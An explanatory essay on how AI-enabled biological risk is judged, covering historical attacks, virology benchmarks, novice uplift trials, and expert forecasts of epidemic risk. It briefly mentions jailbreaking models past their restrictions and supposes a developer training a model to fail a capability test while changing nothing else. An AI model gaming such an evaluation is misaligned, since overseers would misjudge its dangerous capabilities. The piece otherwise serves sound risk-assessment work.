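# Evidence and expert judgement in assessing AI-enabled biological risk

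## What is being judged, and why direct evidence is scarce

AI-enabled biological risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will help someone cause serious harm with a pathogen or a toxin. Concern centres on deliberate attacks, although some forecasts count accidental outbreaks too. In 2023, a White House executive order called for evaluations of whether AI could make biological and other weapons easier to develop (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 2026). Companies, governments and research institutes have since produced a large body of work on the subject. The event they worry about has not happened, so any estimate of the risk has to be inferred from indirect evidence. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a feature in Transformer, an outlet that covers AI, gives the absence of such an event as the reason well-informed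 people still cannot agree on how much to worry.

The debate concerns two kinds of AI system. A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and can answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. A biological design tool is a specialised model trained on biological data to predict or design molecules or genetic sequences. The best known is probably AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, separated the two because their dangers differ. LLMs might help non-experts overcome obstacles that hindered earlier weapons programmes, while combining LLMs with design tools could also increase the greatest harm possible.

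The distinction between them has since become less clear. AI agents, LLM-based systems that carry out work in many steps, can now operate specialised tools on a user's behalf, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the scientific evidence on AI risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, notes that AI-generated designs may not be viable, and that someone has to synthesise and test them to find out. Researchers have used AI models to make working viruses that infect bacteria, but Chan and colleagues know of no published study that has taken a novel human pathogen from AI design through to experimental validation.

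### Five questions

Public argument about the subject tends to run together five questions:

1. What does an AI model know?
2. Does the model help a person do more than they otherwise could?
3. Would anyone try to use that help for an attack?
4. How likely is mass harm?
5. What should governments and companies do?

"Know" here means giving correct answers. Test results in which a model beats scientists measure knowledge in this sense. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. The experts and the model answered the same kind of question, but nobody attempted laboratory work with o3's help, so the comparison doesn't show whether a person would get further with the model than without it.

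Researchers call that difference uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have, such as the internet. Suppose 30 of 100 novices complete an exercise using the internet, and 40 of another 100 complete it when they also have an LLM. The uplift is ten percentage points, regardless of how the LLM would score alone. It is also specific to those novices and that exercise. Chan and colleagues expect specialists to gain mainly speed and breadth, and people from neighbouring fields to gain help filling gaps in their knowledge. State programmes may gain relatively little because they are already highly capable, though a small improvement there could matter more in absolute terms.

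Assessing the risk also requires evidence that people intend to cause harm. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”: Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 that involved generative AI. Some people who plan violence therefore consult chatbots, but it is harder to establish whether the chatbots make them more dangerous. *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, from the Romanian broadcaster Digi24, relays reporting by The Guardian and describes an alleged plot in India in which a doctor and others used chatbots to look for information about making a toxin. It remains unclear whether the chatbots' answers contributed anything to the alleged plot.

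A judgement about the likelihood of mass harm has to combine all of this with the number of attempts, their chance of success and the scale of what follows. Deciding how to respond also depends on values and on the drawbacks of each precaution. A government may reasonably act against a one-in-a-thousand danger when the precaution has few drawbacks, and hesitate over a more likely one when the only remedy would hold back medical research. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models as a precaution, because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build weapons. Their announcements were not estimates of the chance of an attack.

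### From intent to release

A biological attack begins with someone who wants to carry it out. That person or group must then acquire the knowledge and skill, obtain materials and equipment, produce the agent in a usable form, and release it so that it reaches people. Analysts divide this process into different numbers of steps, but in every version failure at one step can end the attempt.

How much an LLM's help matters depends on which step it improves. In a made-up example, a determined group has a 50% chance of arriving at a sound plan, a 2% chance of then producing the agent, and a 20% chance of then releasing it effectively, which gives a 0.2% chance of completing all three steps. An LLM that made a sound plan certain would double that total, but only to 0.4%. An LLM that raised the chance of production from 2% to 20% would increase the original 0.2% tenfold, to 2%.

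The chance of a completed attack may not even double, because the multiplication assumes that groups who need help with planning are as capable in the laboratory as groups who do not. If the groups that need an LLM to plan would fail at production anyway, better plans would not change the chance of a completed attack. On the other hand, an AI system that doubled the chance of success at all three links would multiply the total by eight.

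Much of the argument concerns production, because tacit knowledge, the skill gained by practice that is hard to put into written instructions, matters most there. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led a study of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, told an audience that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", whereas an appropriately trained person can follow the recipe for a chemical weapon (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Researchers disagree about how high a barrier tacit knowledge is and how far LLMs can lower it. Release has received less study. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risk, told Transformer that the operational side of weapons development is less well understood than the laboratory side, which is what most AI evaluations test.

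### The historical record

In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and media organisations. The letters killed five people and sickened 17 others, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation*. Investigators concluded that Bruce Ivins, a government biodefence researcher, had acted alone. He died before they closed the case, so no trial tested the finding. If the investigators were right, the attacker already had the pathogen and years of professional training, so the steps that stop most people were no obstacle to him.

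Bleek's *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* describes the cult's 1990s programme as the most extensive non-state biological weapons effort yet discovered. The cult had considerable wealth and scientific expertise but failed in ten attempts to use aerosolised anthrax or botulinum toxin in a city, according to *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*. Explanations for these failures, which did not deter the cult, include the wrong agents, inadequate facilities and mistakes in handling.

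Aum is better known for its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 14 people by Transformer's count. That attack used sarin, a nerve agent made by chemical synthesis, so its deaths should not be counted as deaths from a biological attack. Writers who cite Aum as proof that a small group can carry out a biological attack have usually confused the sarin attack with the group's biological attempts, which failed.

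Other cases fit the feared pattern only loosely. In 1984 followers of the Rajneeshee movement in the United States contaminated food with salmonella, intending to incapacitate people briefly. They infected 751 people and killed none. Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, also list the Rhodesian government's alleged use of anthrax in the late 1970s. Thousands were infected and at least 82 died, but some researchers dispute that the outbreak was deliberate. The largest of the 71 incidents in their list is the influenza epidemic of 1977–78, which infected millions. Manheim and Lewis consider it nearly certain that human action introduced the virus, but the explanations range from a vaccine trial to a laboratory accident to deliberate release. A forecaster who counts every human-caused epidemic, including accidents, therefore works from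 a very different historical record than one who counts only attacks.

Manheim and Lewis say their own list is, at best, a generous underestimate. States that break the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that has banned such weapons since 1975, have strong reasons to hide it, and laboratories have reasons to hide accidents. An earlier search of the medical literature had found only three of the 71 incidents. Failed plots are even harder to find. Aum's biological programme became known only because police investigated the cult after its sarin attack, and no one knows how many other groups tried and failed without being detected.

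### Two explanations for rarity

*The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* cites an estimate that biological attacks make up 0.02% of all terrorist attacks. One explanation is that they are hard to carry out. Aum's attempts at them failed despite its money and persistence, and Manheim and Lewis note that many terrorist groups have tried to develop pathogens but none has successfully used a dangerous one.

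The other explanation is that few people want to carry them out. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, and almost none of the recipients has ever attacked anyone. Most terrorist groups appear to prefer guns and bombs. David Manheim told Transformer that the first question about terrorism is why there is so little of it, and answered that most people do not want to do it.

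The two explanations can both account for a record of few or no attacks, but they imply very different risks if AI makes attempts more likely to succeed. If 100 groups try each year and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of success, the annual risk of a successful attack is about 1%. The annual risk is also 1% if one group tries every ten years with a one-in-ten chance of success. If AI raised the chance of success to one in five per attempt, the annual risk would rise to nearly 100% in the first case and 2% in the second.

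The explanations overlap, since people with the motive have seldom had the skill. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, fears that AI will close this gap by giving expertise to malicious people of average ability. His argument is sound as far as it goes, but its strength depends on how many such people there are, which we cannot learn from a count of past attacks.

### The arithmetic of rare events

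Nor can a quiet record fix the size of a small risk. If the probability of a large attack is *p* each year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no attack in *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Take the 25 years since the anthrax letters:

| Annual risk | Chance of no large attack in 25 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999²⁵ ≈ 98% |
| 1% | 0.99²⁵ ≈ 78% |
| 20% | 0.8²⁵ ≈ 0.4% |

The record is strong evidence against an annual risk of 20%. It hardly helps distinguish 0.1% from 1%, because 25 years without a large attack was the likely outcome at either level. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally plausible should now put about 56% on the lower and 44% on the higher. If the annual risk were 1%, it would take roughly 300 years for the chance of seeing no large attack to fall below 5%, the usual statistical threshold for a surprising result. The difference still matters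 a good deal for policy, because over the next 25 years an annual risk of 0.1% means a 2.5% chance of at least one large attack, while an annual risk of 1% means a 22% chance.

The record is even shorter for AI. If capable LLMs have been in wide use for three years and have doubled the annual risk of an attack from 1% to 2%, the chance of three years without an attack has fallen only from 97% to 94%. The absence of an AI-enabled attack so far is therefore very weak evidence that AI has made no difference.

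### The evidence that remains

Researchers could normally make up for a thin record with an experiment, but here nobody can run the direct one, in which volunteers attempt the dangerous task with and without AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that researchers who study AI assistance in weapons development, or who publish their results, may inadvertently break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention. Such results can also be an information hazard, meaning that spreading them could help someone do harm even though they are true. Researchers often substitute harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, and must then argue that the findings apply to the dangerous ones too. Some withhold their results, and governments often classify the relevant data, particularly on what states are doing.

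Analysts are left with several kinds of indirect evidence, each suited to some of the five questions and not to others.

| Kind of evidence | What it consists of | Question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Historical record | Known attacks, accidents and failed attempts | Whether people have tried, and what stopped them |
| Tests of AI models | Scores on fixed sets of questions or tasks | What a model knows |
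| Trials with people | Comparisons of people working with and without AI | Whether a model helps |
| Expert forecasts | Probabilities from specialists and practised forecasters | How likely mass harm is |
| Threat assessments | Institutions' reasoned judgements about actors and means | Who might try, and how likely harm is |
| Developers' findings | Companies' tests of their own models | What a model knows, whether it helps, and when to add safeguards |
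| Secret intelligence | Classified information about groups and states | Whether someone is trying |
| Public opinion | Surveys of what people fear and would accept | What governments and companies should do, as far as that turns on public values |

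## What tests of AI models and trials with people have shown

Researchers have gathered experimental evidence in four main ways. They question an AI model on its own, ask people to write plans with and without AI help, give novices problems to solve on a computer, or have novices work in a laboratory. The closer a study comes to real laboratory work, the slower and more expensive it is. Almost every new model therefore comes with benchmark scores, but only one research group has published a large laboratory trial.

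### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known benchmark in this field is probably the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published in April 2025. It measures how well a model troubleshoots laboratory work with viruses. Virologists with doctorates wrote and checked its 322 questions, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*. They tried to write questions that a web search would not answer, and many of the questions include an image. The test covers methods used in both useful and harmful research but leaves out overtly hazardous material.

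SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that troubleshooting was chosen because exam-style questions test academic facts, whereas practical work often depends on interpreting an ambiguous result and deciding what to do next. Scientists learn much of that skill from colleagues rather than textbooks.

In some of SecureBio's tests, the model writes an answer, which graders mark against a rubric. In others, it must select every correct option from a list. Finding only three of four correct options counts as a wrong answer, so a test-taker can know a good deal and still get a low score.

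*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on benchmark questions from their own sub-areas. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the benchmark in April 2025. It outscored 94% of the virologists when compared with each one on the questions that matched that person's specialty, though it still got more than half of the test wrong.

Scores have risen since then. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026, and the model scored 52.0%, higher than every virologist who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already outscored all of them. The newest figures are in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published in December. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, roughly three percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio now puts the expert baseline at 21.6%.

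SecureBio has also written a revised version, VCT-v2, that makes it harder to reach the right answer by a shortcut. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on it. If the two versions are otherwise equally hard, shortcuts do not explain the model's lead over the virologists. On two of SecureBio's other biology benchmarks, the model did worse than earlier models, and SecureBio saw no distinct step change in its biological capabilities.

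Small differences between published scores deserve less attention than they get, for three reasons:

- **Refusals.** SecureBio leaves out the questions that a model declines to answer. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of a companion test on human pathogens, so its high score there rests on the few questions it was willing to answer. GPT-5.5 refused nothing on VCT, which makes its 52.0% easier to interpret.
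- **Different question sets.** The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes another new model, gives results only for questions without images. It counts 279 questions in the full test and excludes 172 of them, which leaves 107. A score on those 107 is not comparable with a score on the whole test.
- **Thin human baselines.** Experts often answer only a subset of the questions. On one of SecureBio's other benchmarks, the only expert whom GPT-5.5 failed to beat had answered two.

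SecureBio now publishes a dashboard of results from running every model with identical settings. This addresses some of these problems, and the dashboard is a better guide to trends than the developers' separate announcements.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

The gap between virologists and the best models is now too wide for any of these complications to close. The result is a strong measure of what a model knows but a much weaker measure of danger. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes VCT as a test of knowledge relevant to risk, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

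Part of the difficulty is that written questions can test tacit knowledge only to the extent that an expert can put it into words. They can test whether someone knows what a disappointing result probably means, but not whether that person has steady hands or would have noticed that the result was disappointing.

The test questions also come from experts and use technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not recognise a wrong answer. A virologist who receives four good suggestions and one bad one can probably discard the bad one, but a novice may spend two weeks on it.

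Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) argue in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* that benchmark scores can understate risk or exaggerate progress. Most benchmarks collect separate questions across a wide range of topics. A model could fail 75% of them and still pose more risk than its low score suggests, because the 25% it answers might add up to fairly complete instructions for one task. A score can exaggerate progress because one underlying improvement may raise the results on ten or twenty related questions at once.

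Ackerman and colleagues also complain that benchmarks take little account of who is asking. A state laboratory might want help with an advanced technique, whereas a small extremist cell would need help with the basics, and its questions might look just like a student's. Existing benchmarks also don't deal thoroughly with the parts of an attack that have little to do with biology, such as avoiding detection. Ackerman and colleagues would have them cover the decision to attack as well, since access to a model might make someone more confident of success. This usefully corrects the habit of treating intent as fixed. But they acknowledge that, to their knowledge, nobody who designs benchmarks has planned or carried out a biological attack, so their own framework has to rely on past cases and deduction too.

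Newer tests require a model to complete a task instead of answering questions. In one, an AI agent rebuilds published biological AI tools from the scientific papers that describe them. SecureBio found that a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards achieved between 78% and 107% of the original tools' performance. Chan and colleagues describe another benchmark on which every LLM agent tested beat the median expert at several computer-based tasks. In three follow-up experiments, a laboratory robot running code written by an OpenAI model assembled DNA with the expected sequence. Such results weaken the assumption that a novice must always do the laboratory work by hand to use a model's knowledge, but only for people who have such a robot and only for tasks it can perform.

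### Planning on paper

None of these tests includes a person trying to do something with the model's help. The earliest studies that did include one mostly covered only information and planning. In a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023, chatbots took less than an hour to name possible pandemic pathogens and suggest ways of acquiring them. The exercise attracted a lot of attention, but it could not measure uplift because it had no comparison with what the same students would have found online without the chatbots.

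RAND, an American research institute, made that comparison in a red-team study, in which people play the adversary. Participants planned a biological attack, some with an LLM and some without, and the researchers compared how viable the plans were. Mouton, Lucas and Guest published the results in 2024, and Chan and colleagues report that they found no statistically significant difference. OpenAI's study of 100 people, published the same year, found at most a mild and statistically non-significant gain in accuracy from GPT-4.

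Both results concern models that came out well before o3, so they are not evidence about the models of late 2026. They also support only a limited conclusion about the models of their own time. "No statistically significant difference" means that chance could explain the observed gap, not that the two sets of plans were shown to be equally good. Even a clear improvement in planning would have left the later steps of an attack untested.

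Researchers can also test a model without a human user by grading what it writes. In another RAND project, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 11 LLMs for step-by-step instructions for common laboratory techniques and used an automated grader to mark the answers. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3, both old models now, performed best. In preliminary checks the grader agreed with human experts about as well as could be hoped, though Persaud and colleagues want a more rigorous study of its accuracy. The method is attractive because it costs little, but, as with every test without a user, a beginner may still fail to follow instructions that satisfy an expert marker.

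### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in February 2026, reported a much more striking result. Researchers gave novices biology problems that could be solved entirely on a computer ("in silico"). Some of the novices could use several LLMs and others only the internet, and they had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The eight sets of problems included questions from VCT.

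Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% confidence interval (loosely, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores.

This is uplift in the proper sense, but a 4.16-fold improvement can still leave most answers wrong. If 5% of the internet group's answers were correct, for example, an improvement of that size would bring the figure to only about 21%.

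The type of task given to the novices also matters. If the task is to answer questions that the model can already answer correctly, a person can do well by copying its answers. Much of the gain in such a study may therefore reflect the model's own benchmark score. Consistent with this, the researchers found that LLMs working alone often did better than novices working with LLMs.

Novices using the models scored lower than the models did on their own, so tests of models alone overstate what novices will achieve. That can be taken as reassuring, but also as worrying, because people may become better at using LLMs, and the gap in scores shows how much they could improve without any advance in the technology.

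In the same study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with potential for misuse. This is a self-report by novices, who may not have known when a model was withholding information or giving a diluted answer. Even so, it is evidence that safeguards on the models they used would not have stopped a determined beginner from getting such information.

### Novices in a laboratory

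How well people do on tasks at a computer does not show how well they would do in a laboratory. Earlier laboratory studies of AI assistance had involved ten people or fewer, or only short tasks. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial. One of the trial's authors explained why in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Models had begun to outperform experts on biology benchmarks, but it was unclear whether a novice could use one to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

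*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a trial with 153 people who had no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

In this randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use LLMs as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The LLM group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block some answers. Everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs before learning which group they were in.

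Participants worked through five exercises in general laboratory technique, using harmless materials. Three of these formed a core series that stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants could try as often as they liked, and they had to choose the right supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

The design guarded against several common sources of error. The researchers registered their main outcome, completion of the core sequence, before the trial began, so they could not choose a more favourable one later. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures, so a group's results could not improve because its weakest members left. They lowered the pass mark for one exercise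 after the trial ended, because the original could not be met with the materials supplied, but they did so before they knew which results belonged to which group.

| Outcome | With LLMs | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell-growing exercise | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 |
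| The same exercise, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |

The group with LLMs did very slightly worse on the main outcome. Many people have taken this to mean that LLMs do not help novices in the laboratory.

### Why four against five cannot show "no effect"

The trial cannot support that conclusion because too few participants completed the sequence. If two more members of the LLM group had done so, that group would have had six completions against five in the other, and the ratio would have risen from 0.79 to about 1.18. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also notes that when only about 6% succeed, one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

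The confidence interval runs from 0.24, which would mean that LLMs cut the success rate by about three-quarters, to 2.62, which would mean they more than doubled it. If seven in a hundred novices succeed with the internet alone, the trial is compatible with anywhere from about two to about 18 in a hundred succeeding with an LLM.

The reported P value of 0.759 means that if LLMs made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 76% chance of no effect. The trial gave no evidence of a benefit, but that is not evidence that there was none.

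A study's statistical power is the probability that it will produce a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size is real. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group would complete the sequence, in which case about 75 people per group would be enough. The exercises proved much harder than either they or the experts who forecast the results had expected.

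Having so few successes greatly reduced the trial's statistical power. Hong and colleagues calculate that if LLMs had raised the share of novices who finished from 6.6% to about 12% (an odds ratio of 2), the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting the effect. It would have had a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17% (an odds ratio of 3).

By a similar rough calculation, a trial would need about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as Active Site had, to have a 90% chance of detecting the rise from 6.6% to 12%. Alternatively, it could give people more time or set exercises that more of them can finish.

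### What the rest of the data add

Because nine successes are too few to learn much from, Hong and colleagues also looked at the individual exercises and at how far people got. The LLM group had the higher success rate in four of the five exercises. The difference was largest in the cell-growing exercise, which the LLM group also completed about six days sooner on average. Among regular attenders, that difference was statistically significant. However, it was one of several comparisons, and the researchers did not adjust for the greater chance that one would look significant by luck.

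The researchers then divided four of the exercises into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The LLM group was ahead at 21 of them, but these leads are not independent evidence. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of an exercise has also passed the first four, so a single early advantage can be counted several times. In a statistical model that allowed for the order of the steps, the probability that LLMs helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the exercise. LLMs probably helped novices to get started and to get further, even where they did not help them finish.

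Finally, the researchers combined the results of all five exercises in one Bayesian model, which started from a broad range of possible effects and narrowed it using the data. The model also allowed for differences in difficulty between exercises and in skill between people. The researchers estimated that an LLM would multiply a novice's chance of success by 1.42 at a typical exercise (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and by 1.32 for the core sequence as a whole (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35).

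The upper limit of 2.62 matches the one for the main outcome only by coincidence, as the two come from different calculations. If the statistical model's assumptions are sound, there is only about a 2.5% chance that the true effect on a typical exercise is larger than this. A tripling looks unlikely, and a tenfold increase can be discounted for these users, AI models and exercises. A doubling is still possible. LLMs may also have slightly hindered users, although the odds that they helped are about six to one under the statistical model.

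"Modest" is a fair description of a 1.4-fold gain, but the practical size of the gain depends on the baseline success rate. If 30% of novices would succeed at an exercise with the internet alone, a 1.42-fold gain would raise that to 43%, and a 2.62-fold gain would raise it to 79%. The planners had assumed that LLMs would roughly double completion of the core sequence, and a doubling is still within the model's interval. Their clearest error was in estimating how many people would finish at all.

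The pooled analysis is more precise, but the researchers chose it after they had seen how few people completed the exercises, and it assumes that results from one exercise are informative about another. As an estimate of the effect's size, it deserves more weight than the count of four against five, but less than an equally precise result from an analysis planned in advance.

### Why the models did not help more

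The obvious explanation is that the novices lacked the tacit knowledge to carry out steps that the models could describe correctly. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM, which suggests that they needed to see techniques performed. Over the eight weeks, the LLM users became less confident that the models were useful, while the internet group became more convinced that LLMs would have helped them.

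More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells without a mentor, although this is supposed to be a classic case of a skill that people learn from one. The LLM group had more trouble with an exercise that depended on choosing the right DNA fragments and supplies, a task on which the models often gave wrong answers. LLM users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND later examined the participants' conversations with the models and found frequent incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

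The participants may also not have known how to use the models well. Forty per cent of the LLM group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But those who used LLMs more did no better in the cell-growing exercise, so encouraging people to ask more questions might not have changed much.

These explanations lead to different expectations about the future. If wrong advice was the main obstacle, more accurate models should produce more uplift, and models have become more accurate. If novices asked poor questions, practice and better interfaces could help even without better models. If novices lacked physical skill, improvements in the information models provide will help less. The trial suggests that all three played a part, but its results do not show how much each contributed. A lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to have been the only obstacle, so it is hard to treat the 2025 result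 as a lasting limit.

### How far the result reaches

Active Site tested the models of mid-2025. GPT-5 became available to participants only on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. The best VCT score has since risen from o3's 43.8% to about 61%. No formula converts this gain of 17 percentage points into laboratory success, and the trial's results give reason not to assume that one exists. But the ceiling of 2.6 applies only to the models that participants used, not to GPT-6.2 Astra.

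The result may also not hold for other groups. The participants were beginners who worked alone for four hours a day and were not allowed to study the tasks at home. A determined group could take longer, pool its skills or recruit someone with training. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more from an LLM than complete novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Active Site found no sign that prior experience changed the effect, but it looked at only one exercise, and nobody in the trial had much experience.

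Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary supplies. It divided the work into separate exercises, some of them simplified, and participants did not have to combine them into a single project or work in secret. The models' safety filters were also off, so the trial shows little about how much help an ordinary customer would receive. Because some differences from real conditions made success easier and others made it harder, the completion rates cannot serve as estimates of how often real groups would succeed. The ratio between the two groups' rates is more likely to hold outside the trial, but only for similar people and tasks.

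AI probably helps less with laboratory work than with tasks at a computer. The gain was 4.16-fold at the computer and 1.42-fold in the laboratory, and Chan and colleagues agree that AI has so far helped mainly with digital tasks. They also warn, with good reason, against comparing such estimates directly. The two studies used different people, models and tasks, and answering a question correctly is different from completing an experiment successfully. The difference between 4.16 and 1.42 therefore does not measure how much of the benefit is lost in physical work, or how much tacit knowledge matters.

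A laboratory trial with current models would settle more than another benchmark could, but no one has published a randomised trial of novices doing laboratory work with the models of 2026. Chan and colleagues recommend that future studies report results separately for users with different levels of expertise. They also recommend measuring information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure individually. These measurements would show which step an LLM had improved, which a single completion rate cannot show.

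## What experts forecast

No experiment covers everything that determines how likely mass harm is, so researchers also ask specialists and experienced forecasters to estimate the probability, using a structured procedure called elicitation. The main estimates range from 0.3% to 21%. Much of that gap comes from differences between the questions, so their wording matters as much as the answers.

### The 2025 study of LLMs and epidemics

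In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how particular LLM abilities would change the risk of a large epidemic. Superforecasters are generalists who have made unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of a consortium for engineering biology, people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think-tank researchers. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate. Expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology was reported by 59%, in biosecurity alone by 24%, and in laboratory biology alone by 17%.

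Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They also estimated this probability under 13 scenarios in which LLMs had reached a specified level of ability by early 2026. In one, LLMs matched the best of five teams of virologists on VCT, the troubleshooting benchmark. In another, LLMs performed strongly on long written questions about biological threats.

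Respondents also estimated how much two kinds of safeguard would help if AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus. The first required AI companies to keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its restrictions. The second was a law in major economies requiring companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

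| Scenario | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No added assumption (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| LLMs match the top team of virologists on VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards in place | 0.4% |

An annual risk of 0.3% is about one in 330, and 1.5% is about one in 67. If each epidemic killed 100,000 people, the minimum the question counts, this increase would add an expected 1,200 deaths a year. The true expectation would be higher because the question also covers larger epidemics.

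These figures are medians, so half the experts gave a higher answer and half a lower one. The error bars on the institute's charts show the uncertainty in the median, not how much the experts disagreed. If five experts answered 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the median would be 0.3%, even though the highest answer was a thousand times the lowest. The institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar to the experts'.

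The second and third rows of the table show a surprising result. The median risk was 1.25% if half of all non-experts could make a living virus and 1.5% if LLMs did well on a troubleshooting test, although the first scenario sounds much more dangerous. With 46 respondents, the difference may be chance, but an expert who reasoned step by step from capability to harm would surely have rated the first scenario as much riskier. Most likely, many participants gave similar numbers to any scenario that struck them as considerably worse than today.

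### What a conditional forecast claims

Most participants thought LLMs would not match the top virologists until after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Concluding from this that the experts now put the annual risk at 1.5% would misread what they were forecasting.

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. The assumed event need not be a cause of the forecast one. For example, a forecaster would expect more road accidents on a day when everyone carries an umbrella, but taking the umbrellas away would not reduce accidents, because rain explains both.

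The VCT scenario could have raised the experts' forecasts in two ways. A model that troubleshoots as well as a virologist might help an attacker directly. Its arrival in early 2026 would also show that AI was advancing several years faster than most participants expected, so the models of 2028 would probably be even more capable. The 1.5% combines both effects. A company that trained its model to fail the VCT but changed nothing else would remove little of the additional risk the experts had in mind.

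The two medians also imply something about how surprising the scenario was. Let *q* be the probability that a forecaster gives to LLMs matching the top team by early 2026. The baseline must then be an average of the risk with and without that event, weighted by *q*:

baseline = *q* × (risk if they match) + (1 − *q*) × (risk if they do not)

Suppose one forecaster gave both median answers. If *q*, the probability of an early match, is 10%, then 0.3% = 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × (risk without an early match), so the risk without an early match is about 0.17%. If *q* is 20%, that risk has to be zero, and any higher value of *q* would be contradictory. This forecaster must therefore have thought an early match unlikely, which fits the dates that participants gave. However, the two medians may come from different people, so this limit on *q* applies to each forecaster and not to the panel as a whole.

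Once the condition comes true, a forecaster who has learned nothing else should move to 1.5%. In practice, forecasters also learn how it came true. Someone who sees a model pass the test while novices still struggle in the laboratory may reasonably decide that the test was a weaker sign of danger than they had assumed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most participants in a later exercise slightly lowered their forecasts for 2028 after seeing evidence of this kind from Active Site's laboratory trial. They also predicted that a future trial showing a fivefold uplift would go with a doubling of the risk. That forecast is also conditional and open to the same two readings.

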